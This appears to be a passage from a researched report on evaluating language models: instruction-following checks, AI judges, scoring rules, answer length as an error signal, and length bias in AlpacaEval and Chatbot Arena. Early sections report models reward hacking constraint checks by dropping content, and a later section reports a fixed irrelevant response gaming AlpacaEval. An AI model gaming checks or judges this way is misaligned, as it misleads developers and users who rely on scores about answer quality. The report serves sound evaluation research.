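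The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints. One of their training experiments gives firmer support. Models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on limits of 1 to 20. If a model can't fully transfer a skill from one sentence limit to another, it probably transfers even less to a new type of constraint.

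### Training a model to pass the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also used such checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depended only on whether an answer satisfied its constraints. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare the overall quality of answers.

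| | Before training | Rewarded for checks | Rewarded for checks and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone raised both adherence scores and lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. The model's score on school maths problems fell by only about one point, from 84.3 to 83.2.

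One prompt combined a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices with instructions to write at least 972 words, highlight six sections, use the word "interview" at least five times and include four other keywords. The model kept repeating the five keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to prevent such answers. A second model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, supplied part of the reward. An answer that satisfied any constraints gained an extra point if this model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the lost quality, but the gain over the original model on IFBench shrank from 19 points to fewer than five.

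Part of the loss in quality could be an unavoidable result of following the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade how well answers met the basic request, with the constraints removed from the prompt, and it rated the answers from before training higher. Even the best possible summary in which every word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read worse than an ordinary summary, so a judge that isn't shown the constraint will mark it down.

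*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that most of the loss in answer quality is avoidable. The researchers trained five versions of small open models on the checks. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where a model passed the checks both before and after training. The models had already given better answers to these prompts while meeting the constraints, so the constraints can't explain the decline.

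The trained models often passed the checks by leaving things out. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. On three other tests, which use rubrics (lists of criteria graded one by one), training on the checks improved only 14 of 45 scores. Researchers can also train models on rubrics directly, but that has its own problems.

Yoon and colleagues then added a small bonus for answers that the original model scored as plausible responses to the request without its constraints. Simply rewarding plausibility failed because the model learned to write long, repetitive text in which each word was easy to predict. They therefore set a range for each prompt, from the plausibility of the original model's answer to the full prompt up to that of its answer to the request alone. Answers within the range got the bonus, and answers above it got no reward at all. This raised the average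 IFBench score to 34.6 while quality stayed at 4.6. Adherence improved less than half as much as with checks alone, so much of that larger gain may have come from answers that sacrificed content.

The most advanced models show similar behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one IFBench request with a full explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but got a quality rating of 2.00. Across the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those with higher adherence scores tended to give worse answers. Other differences between the models could partly explain this pattern, and all the quality ratings came from AI judges. Still, a buyer who chose among these models by IFBench score would tend to get worse answers. Artificial Analysis, a widely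 used comparison site, assesses instruction following by those scores alone.

### When an AI judge does the checking

Code can't check whether a performance review is constructive or a slogan is memorable, so companies often use AI judges to check such instructions. Asking the same judge to count words is convenient but risky. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured how repeatable such judgments are. Shergadwala works at Workday, which makes human-resources software, and used two tasks from that field: writing performance reviews and statements of a worker's career goals.

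Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a text for each of 80 invented workers. The same models then judged all 320 texts against lists of yes-or-no questions. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero and gave a short reason with each verdict.

The verdicts hardly changed between repeated runs, with average agreement of 99.3% or higher for both tasks, on objective and subjective questions alike. The reasons varied much more. Shergadwala measured this by extracting the main number, quotation or claim from each reason, grouping the ones that matched, and calculating the share of runs in the largest group.

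| Question for the judge | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|
| Does the review have 200 words or fewer? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is its headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does it mention at least two listed skills? | 92% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

A judge asked whether a text is under 200 words might find 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and answer "yes" both times. Shergadwala calls this a trap because the consistent answers hide that the judge isn't really counting.

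The low percentages somewhat overstate the problem. The grouping treated 155 words and 156 words as different reasons, so a judge whose count was off by one would be marked as having unstable reasons even when its verdict was correct. Disagreement about the exact count matters mainly for texts near the limit. For subjective questions, different reasons needn't conflict. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another as evidence of action-oriented writing could be right both times.

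The high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because answers can be identical and still wrong, as Bot A's were. The study did not measure how often the verdicts were right, though for word limits a program could easily have checked them by counting the words.

Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything that can be counted and AI judges only for what code can't check. The advice would hold even if newer judges counted perfectly, because code is cheaper and always gives the same result. For tone and style, a team would have to compare the AI judge's verdicts with people's.

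### How the scoring rule changes the result

Code that checks responses can repeat the same error every time it runs. Such errors affect accuracy tests as well as adherence checks, because a program has to find the model's answer in the text before marking it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee audited small open models under five versions of each prompt and found a serious fault of this kind in their own software.

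One version told the model to think step by step about a multiple-choice question and then give the letter of the answer on the last line. The program accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter. It therefore marked a response ending with "The correct answer is B" as wrong, although the model had arguably followed the instruction.

On ARC-Challenge, a test with four options per question, five models averaged 14.2% accuracy under this rule, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same texts for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 75.5%. They also tried adding a short cue to the end of each text and letting the model choose only A, B, C or D, which gave 80.8%, close to the average of 79.6% on the other four versions of the prompt.

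Even the two repairs produced different scores for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which got 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the forced choice. The model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so the search found no clear answer. A developer might reasonably count that as a failure or as a correct answer with a formatting problem, but the choice changes the score by almost 19 points.

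A score below chance is an obvious sign that something is broken. A faulty rule that lowered a model's score by five points would be much harder to notice, and could easily change the model's rank.

Putting the instruction before the text instead of next to the final question also lowered all five models' accuracy at classifying short texts, such as news items by topic. The drops ranged from 6 to 47 points, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on news topics. The same change made little difference on longer reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a lone sentence may leave it unclear whether the model should classify the sentence or continue it, but they did not test this.

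Their program also had to read the models' stated confidence. With one version of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a usable number in only 0.2% of its replies on a test of film-review sentiment. On most other combinations of prompt and test, it gave one in at least 80% of its replies. Averaging over all the prompts would hide the failure, and a calibration score based only on the usable replies would leave out nearly all the replies to that prompt.

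These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected by a change of prompt. A program that looks for the answer in the wrong place will misread the output of any model, however capable. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the exact scoring rule with the prompt and keeping the full text of every answer so that others can rescore it.

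## Answer length as a warning sign of error

If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a word count could help flag errors even when a request sets no length limit. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) reported this pattern and claimed that length alone can rival elaborate methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

### Length compared with established detectors

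Janiak and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, about 11,600 questions and told them to answer "as briefly as possible". The questions came from NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches; TriviaQA; and SQuAD, whose questions are longer and more complex. Each model gave one answer per question at a low temperature, and GPT-4o mini graded it against a reference answer. The model then gave ten more answers at temperature 1 for detectors that need several samples.

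The researchers tried three length scores: the length of one answer, the average length of the ten samples, and the standard deviation of their lengths. They ran every test twice, with and without five short example answers in the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the three datasets.

| Score | Llama, examples | Mistral, examples | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples |
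|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 |

Semantic entropy is high when the sampled answers differ in meaning, and perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations of the ten answers differ.

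The results only partly support the claim that length rivals these detectors. Semantic entropy did better than all three length scores in every column. With examples in the prompt, variation in length came close for Llama, at 0.751 compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral it reached only 0.610, compared with 0.732, and without examples it was barely better than guessing. Average length was steadier, and for Mistral with examples it beat every established detector except semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's lead over average length was larger without examples.

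The best length score also differs between the two models, so a team would need graded answers to choose a score. Average length and variation in length both require ten samples, so they save only the step of comparing meanings that semantic entropy requires. Of the three scores, only the length of a single answer takes almost no extra computation, but it ranks a wrong answer above a right one only about two times in three.

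Some of that signal may come from refusals. The researchers counted replies such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" as hallucinations, and these are much longer than a one-word answer. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. Using length to detect refusals isn't very useful, since any reader can see them. However, refusals explain little of Mistral's results, because they made up at most about 7% of its wrong answers.

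Some established detectors may depend on length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that the score mainly picks up differences in length. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because uncertainty could make answers both longer and more varied. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) describes a better check, matching hallucinated and correct answers so that both groups have similar lengths. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530. A detector that still works on the matched answers must be using something other than length.

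### A grader that penalised long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that many researchers had tested detectors by labelling an answer wrong if its ROUGE score against a reference answer fell below a threshold, such as 0.3.

One question asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". A model's reply named the novel and its author and gave 1813 as the year of publication. It had 12 words and shared one with the reference, so its ROUGE score was 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15, which counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes", which counts as right.

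Answer length looks like an excellent detector of errors under ROUGE's labels because those labels depend on length. Without examples in the prompt, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE's labels and 0.644 with the AI judge's. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that if a grader's mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, they make the AUROC noisier and can pull it towards 0.5, but don't favour one detector over another. They also proved that if the mistakes and the scores both depend on length, the AUROC is biased and can put the detectors in the wrong order.

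In their experiments, length was competitive when the labels were based on shared words or embeddings, but it came last when the labels came from AI judges, which agreed best with people on 450 answers. Janiak and colleagues also used an AI judge but got a better result for length. The two teams tested different sets of models, so the usefulness of length probably depends on how each model tends to answer.

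Janiak and colleagues report that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance when an AI judge replaces ROUGE. The figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the drop of 0.268 by the lower score, but dividing it by the starting score gives about 31%. Comparing both scores with the 0.5 expected from guessing is more informative, and it shows that perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage.

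### Checking the graders

To find out which grader to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the AI judge disagreed.

One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, but the results table lists it as 0.401. Human assessors judged only about 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% for the AI judge. ROUGE and the AI judge each marked as wrong about 96% of the answers that the assessors considered wrong.

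These figures make ROUGE look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the sample contains so many disputed answers. Measured against the AI judge's labels for all the answers, ROUGE's precision ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The judge made mistakes too, since people accepted about a quarter of the sampled answers that it had marked as wrong. But ROUGE's most common error was penalising correct answers for their length, which makes it especially unsuitable for testing a length detector.

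In a further experiment, the researchers lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, which added no facts, and recalculated the AUROC. On NQ-Open it rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four. The way ROUGE is calculated may explain the rise. A five-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.33 and passes, but the same answer repeated once scores 0.18 and fails. Repetition can therefore change an answer's label without changing whether the answer is true. The experiment is good evidence against using ROUGE as a grader, but it doesn't show whether naturally long answers are more often wrong.

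### Reasoning models

Responses from reasoning models vary much more in length. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong responses on six sets of maths and science problems. Longer responses were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong because the models ran out of room, but the pattern also held for complete responses well below the limit.

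*U-Space* (2026) also found that wrong responses tended to be longer, with the median wrong response 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across four benchmarks. The lengths of right and wrong responses still overlapped heavily, and the researchers warn that length alone is not enough to judge a single answer.

In Althoubi's tests of eight open models, answer length predicted errors better on open-ended maths (AUROC 0.757 to 0.965) than on multiple-choice questions (0.521 to 0.798). Training in reasoning was not necessary, since on the MATH-500 problems length worked best for Gemma 3 27B, which has had no such training. Althoubi attributes the results on open-ended maths to its wide range of answer lengths, which follow the difficulty of the problems.

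Length also transferred poorly. For all eight models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four sets of questions than on MATH-500. For six of the models, this drop was the largest of any signal in the study.

Other apparent signs of doubt can simply reflect length, since a longer response has room for more expressions such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of these expressions predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi statistically removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

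### Chest X-ray reports

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested answer length as a warning sign in medicine. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three separate questions about 856 chest X-rays. The models had to describe everything visible, say whether the image showed a particular finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). A program compared the answers with labels taken from radiologists' reports and counted an answer as hallucinated if it invented a finding or left one out.

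Hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters, and the others averaged 402. Over all 15,408 answers, length had an AUROC of 0.782. The results for each type of question were very different:

| Question | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 0.789 |
| Full description | 0.645 |
| Is a particular finding present? | 0.449 |

On the narrow yes-or-no questions, answer length was a slightly worse predictor of errors than guessing. Wang and Li attribute this to short answers varying little in length.

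Length did better for some individual models, with AUROCs of 0.898 for Gemini and 0.908 for InternVL2, an open model. But much of this may reflect the type of question. Gemini hallucinated in 21% of its yes-or-no answers, which averaged 187 characters, and in 97% of its diagnoses, which averaged 1,834. A developer already knows the type of question, so could flag every description and diagnosis, and no yes-or-no answers, without measuring length. Based on the published hallucination rates, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.91 for Gemini and 0.90 for InternVL2, about the same as length.

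Wang and Li identify 745 characters as the best threshold for flagging long answers. It catches 68.7% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10.7% of the others. Since about 72% of answers contained a hallucination, roughly 94% of the flagged ones would contain one. But so would about 47% of the answers below the threshold, so a doctor couldn't treat a short answer as safe.

### Longer answers from better models

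In legal research, models that write longer answers tend to perform better. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 413 questions about US law, with tools for searching the web and court opinions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion in a rubric written by practising lawyers and its citations were valid. The Spearman correlation between a model's average answer length and its pass rate was about 0.7, though with only 13 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

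GPT-5.4-mini wrote the shortest answers, at about 350 words, and had the lowest pass rate, 12.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest, at about 2,320 words, and came third with 38.5%. Drozdov and colleagues think that length correlates with general ability here but doesn't itself improve answers. GPT-5.5 came second with 40.0%, although its answers averaged only about 990 words. The lawyers' reference answers averaged 536 words.

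The grading may also favour long answers, even if the graders themselves have no preference for length. The rubrics had 9.4 criteria on average, so a short answer can easily miss one. Extra material seems to carry no penalty unless it includes an invalid citation.

These results don't contradict the evidence that wrong answers run long, because Drozdov and colleagues compared different models, not right and wrong answers from the same one. In an invented example, three models each answer the same ten questions:

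| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, each 40 words | 6, each 60 words | 52 words |
| B | 6, each 90 words | 4, each 110 words | 98 words |
| C | 8, each 140 words | 2, each 160 words | 144 words |

Within each model, every wrong answer is longer than every right one, so length has an AUROC of 1 for detecting errors. Across models, those with longer average answers are more accurate, so the Spearman correlation between average length and accuracy is also 1.

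Pooling all 30 answers would hide both patterns. The wrong answer is longer in only 100 of the 216 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, an AUROC of 0.46. A single threshold of 100 words would flag 14 answers, eight of them right, and miss all six of Model A's errors. Separate thresholds of 50, 100 and 150 words would catch all 12 errors with no false alarms.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice questions about radiology and found almost no link between answer length and correctness, though pooling the answers may have hidden one. The median length was 280 tokens for right answers and 256 for wrong ones. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. The effect sizes are equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.52 without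 the report and 0.50 with it.

The researchers seem to have combined the answers of all the models, whose accuracy without the reports ranged from 37% to 88%. Patterns within models could therefore have cancelled out opposite patterns across models. The multiple-choice format is a simpler explanation, since Althoubi's results were weak on such questions.

Within a single model, longer reasoning can also accompany better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found this for most of the models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of cases where its reasoning was shortest and 0.58 on the quarter where it was longest. The gains were modest and scores varied a lot within each quarter, but treating long reasoning as a warning sign would have flagged some of the model's better answers.

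### Why wrong answers run long

Hard questions tend to produce both long responses and errors. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that responses grew longer as maths problems became more difficult. To that extent, a warning based on response length is a rough measure of difficulty.

Problem difficulty can't fully explain why wrong responses tend to be longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took 150 maths problems, sampled ten responses to each from two small reasoning models, and kept only the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. On the same problem, wrong responses were on average over 5,500 tokens longer than correct ones. Responses that reached a token limit before finishing may account for part of this gap.

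Long answers also contain more claims, and each claim can be wrong. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing an error and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

Longer answers tend to make more claims, which could explain results in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). On the dataset with the most varied answer lengths, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. If all claims were equally likely to be wrong, the longest answers would need about six times as many claims as the shortest to explain this rise. Within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so it helped little in choosing between answers of similar length.

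Reasoning models sometimes get stuck in loops, repeating the same steps until they reach their output limit. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong reasoning after accounting for length. On one of two sets of tasks, the wrong reasoning repeated more five-word phrases, but on the other there was no clear difference. A developer worried about loops can count repeated phrases directly, which takes only slightly more computation than counting words.

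Janiak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one early mistake can also lead a model to add more false detail to support it.

The right response to a length warning depends on why the answer is long. A hard question may need a stronger model or a person. If the answer makes many claims, someone needs to check each one, because asking for a shorter answer would remove true claims along with false ones. If the model is looping, the software can stop it and try again.

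### When a length alarm is usable

A length alarm is most promising for one model answering one type of question, where answer lengths vary widely, as they do in open-ended maths but not in yes-or-no questions. A team should set the threshold on its own graded answers and use a grader that isn't sensitive to length, such as an exact check of the final number. It should also compare the alarm with a simpler method, such as flagging every answer to a risky type of question.

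A length threshold for flagging errors needs rechecking whenever the model or prompt changes. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, training a model to reason more briefly shortened both its right and wrong responses. A threshold set before the training would have missed errors that it used to catch.

If a system samples several responses to each question, a developer can compare their lengths, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each response with the average length of the correct responses to the same question. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and lower for responses that were much shorter or much longer, so an alarm should cover unusually short responses too. On the easiest and hardest questions, length made little difference. In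 a real product nobody knows which responses are correct, so the developer would have to use the average length of all of them.

Length has been less useful for choosing among sampled answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using it to identify failed responses when taking a vote. Althoubi weighted votes by length and other signals, but none of 280 comparisons across methods, models and datasets showed a significant improvement over a plain majority vote. Althoubi did not test discarding the longest responses. A developer could start by discarding those that hit the token limit, since they are almost always wrong and software can detect them without extra computation.

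## Rankings that reward longer answers

A long answer can be a sign that a model has made a mistake, but AI judges have often preferred long answers to short ones. Rankings based on their choices can therefore partly reflect length. The best-documented case is AlpacaEval, a cheap automatic test of chatbots from Stanford University. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the test's results depended on length and proposed a correction.

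### How an AI judge produces a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 requests, chosen to represent what people typed into the demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, which in 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each request. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three requests, the win rate would be 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

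The software shows the two answers in random order so that neither model benefits from its answer's position. The designers did not control for length at first, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once developers were competing on a public leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than they could have exploited a human's.

Dubois and colleagues tested this by adding one instruction to the prompt. They told the model either to give "as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate against its normal answers of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

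The instruction could also reverse the order of two models. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.7% and 15.8% under normal conditions, but Claude rose to 24.4% when asked for detail. Some of that gain may have been deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but a buyer reading the leaderboard would have mistaken the effect of the prompt for a difference between the models.

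### Taking length out of the win rate

The correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. It starts with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more and negative numbers give less. The three terms are:

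- The model term says how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general.
- The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length matters less and less.
- The question term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others.

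Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each request once, using all the models together. They fitted the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability for every request and averaged the results.

In an invented example with two requests, a model has a model term of −0.50 and a length coefficient of 0.8. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first request and two standard deviations longer on the second.

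| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Question term | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Length term | 0.8 × 0.76 = +0.61 | 0.8 × 0.96 = +0.77 |
| Sum | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| Probability of winning | 60% | 49% |
| Sum without the length term | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Probability without the length term | 45% | 31% |

The win rate falls from 55% to 38%. The judge slightly preferred this model's answers to the baseline's, but in the regression, their length accounts for the advantage.

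The size of the correction depends on the length coefficient, which the regression estimates by comparing requests where the model wrote much more than the baseline with requests where it wrote about the same amount or less. If a model writes more than the baseline on every request, there are no equal-length comparisons, and the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

The next table shows how the correction changed the results of the brief and detailed prompts.

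| Model | Brief, plain | Brief, corrected | Normal, plain | Normal, corrected | Detailed, plain | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
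| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked best for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral, whose range almost disappeared. It helped the other models less. Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail, enough to match the score of GPT-4's normal answers. The table can't show whether that gain is leftover bias or a fair reward for more helpful answers.

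### Agreement with human voters

Dubois and colleagues compared both versions with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For the 38 models that appeared in both rankings, the Spearman correlation was 0.94 with plain win rates and 0.98 with length-controlled ones. The typical gap between a model's two ranks shrank from nearly four places to about two. The improvement could still have been luck, since the test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

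Models that wrote shorter answers moved up. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The models that lost the most were mostly open models trained on human or automated preferences, which Dubois and colleagues say fits with such models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

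People voting on Chatbot Arena also liked long answers, so their votes were not a neutral standard. The corrected ranking's higher correlation with those votes therefore suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than the voters', or of a different kind. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking measures only quality.

### What the correction assumes

Setting the length term to zero assumes that length affects the judge but not the quality of the answer, which is sometimes false. If a customer asks how to return a jacket, an answer that gives the deadline, the address and the refund time is both longer and better than one that gives only the deadline. If a model tends to win on requests where it includes such details, the regression will attribute some of those wins to length and remove them. In the legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, models with longer answers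 tended to pass more often, so a correction of this kind could have taken away some deserved credit.

The correction also doesn't penalise padding. If a model uses 300 words where 100 would do, the correction removes the advantage it got from the extra 200, but doesn't mark it down for wasting the reader's time. A company that wants short answers has to measure length separately.

Equalising the lengths of two answers does not remove a judge's other biases. Dubois and colleagues found some sign that judges favour their own answers, though the order of five models stayed the same whether GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large was judging. A more serious bias is that a judge may give too little weight to whether an answer is true. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and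 instruction following.

### A winner that ignored the question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fixed response, unrelated to the questions, could achieve top-ranked win rates on AlpacaEval, even with length control, and on two similar tests.

This is compatible with a correlation of 0.98. All 38 models in the sample were real attempts to answer people's requests, and the more capable ones tend to score well with both the AI judge and human voters, so the two rankings agree. The correlation doesn't show how the judge would rank an entrant built to please it without answering, because the sample included none. Validating a metric only on honest entrants may be enough for private comparisons between versions of a product, but not for a public contest in which a high place is worth money.

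Dubois and colleagues tested one form of manipulation and found a weakness created by the length correction itself. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set of answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%. The first version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers being short. Limiting how much the length term could explain brought the rate down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

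Anyone who publishes a ranking can run similar checks by submitting deliberately useless entries and seeing how they rank. Low scores for these entries don't prove that the ranking is safe, since somebody may think of another useless entry that scores well. But if any useless entry does score well, that is a clear reason not to trust the ranking.

### Chatbot Arena's correction for style

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, began to correct the site's ranking for style in August 2024, when it published *Does style matter?*. The site already used the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression, to turn votes into scores, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The regression gives each language model a strength and predicts the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. The researchers added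 four terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

They divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, which reflects how different the lengths look to a reader better than the raw difference does. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33.

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Length had by far the largest effect of the four.

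AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Chatbot Arena's correction estimates one effect for all models. On Chatbot Arena, a model whose long answers won votes with useful explanations therefore loses as much credit as one that padded its answers to the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to separate the two effects. When Arena later added a correction for how positive an answer sounds, it still described its analysis as observational.

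There is also a case for not correcting rankings for style. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and that training has value even if it only makes models more fun to use. The uncorrected votes may well be the better guide for someone choosing a chatbot for casual conversation, but a hospital or law firm has less reason to care which answers voters enjoyed.

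### How the site ranks models in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, still bases its text ranking on votes between pairs of answers. It normally collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and it weights the votes so that the scores don't depend on how often each model appears.

Style control seems to have become the default. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the ranking for search assistants would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there. This implies that the other text rankings used the style-controlled version. Arena was still publishing style-controlled text scores in 2026, when a staff member updated them after the user andreferretti reported a missing model in *Text style control is out of sync*. Scale AI's competing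 ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load.

Arena now controls for other biases the same way. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

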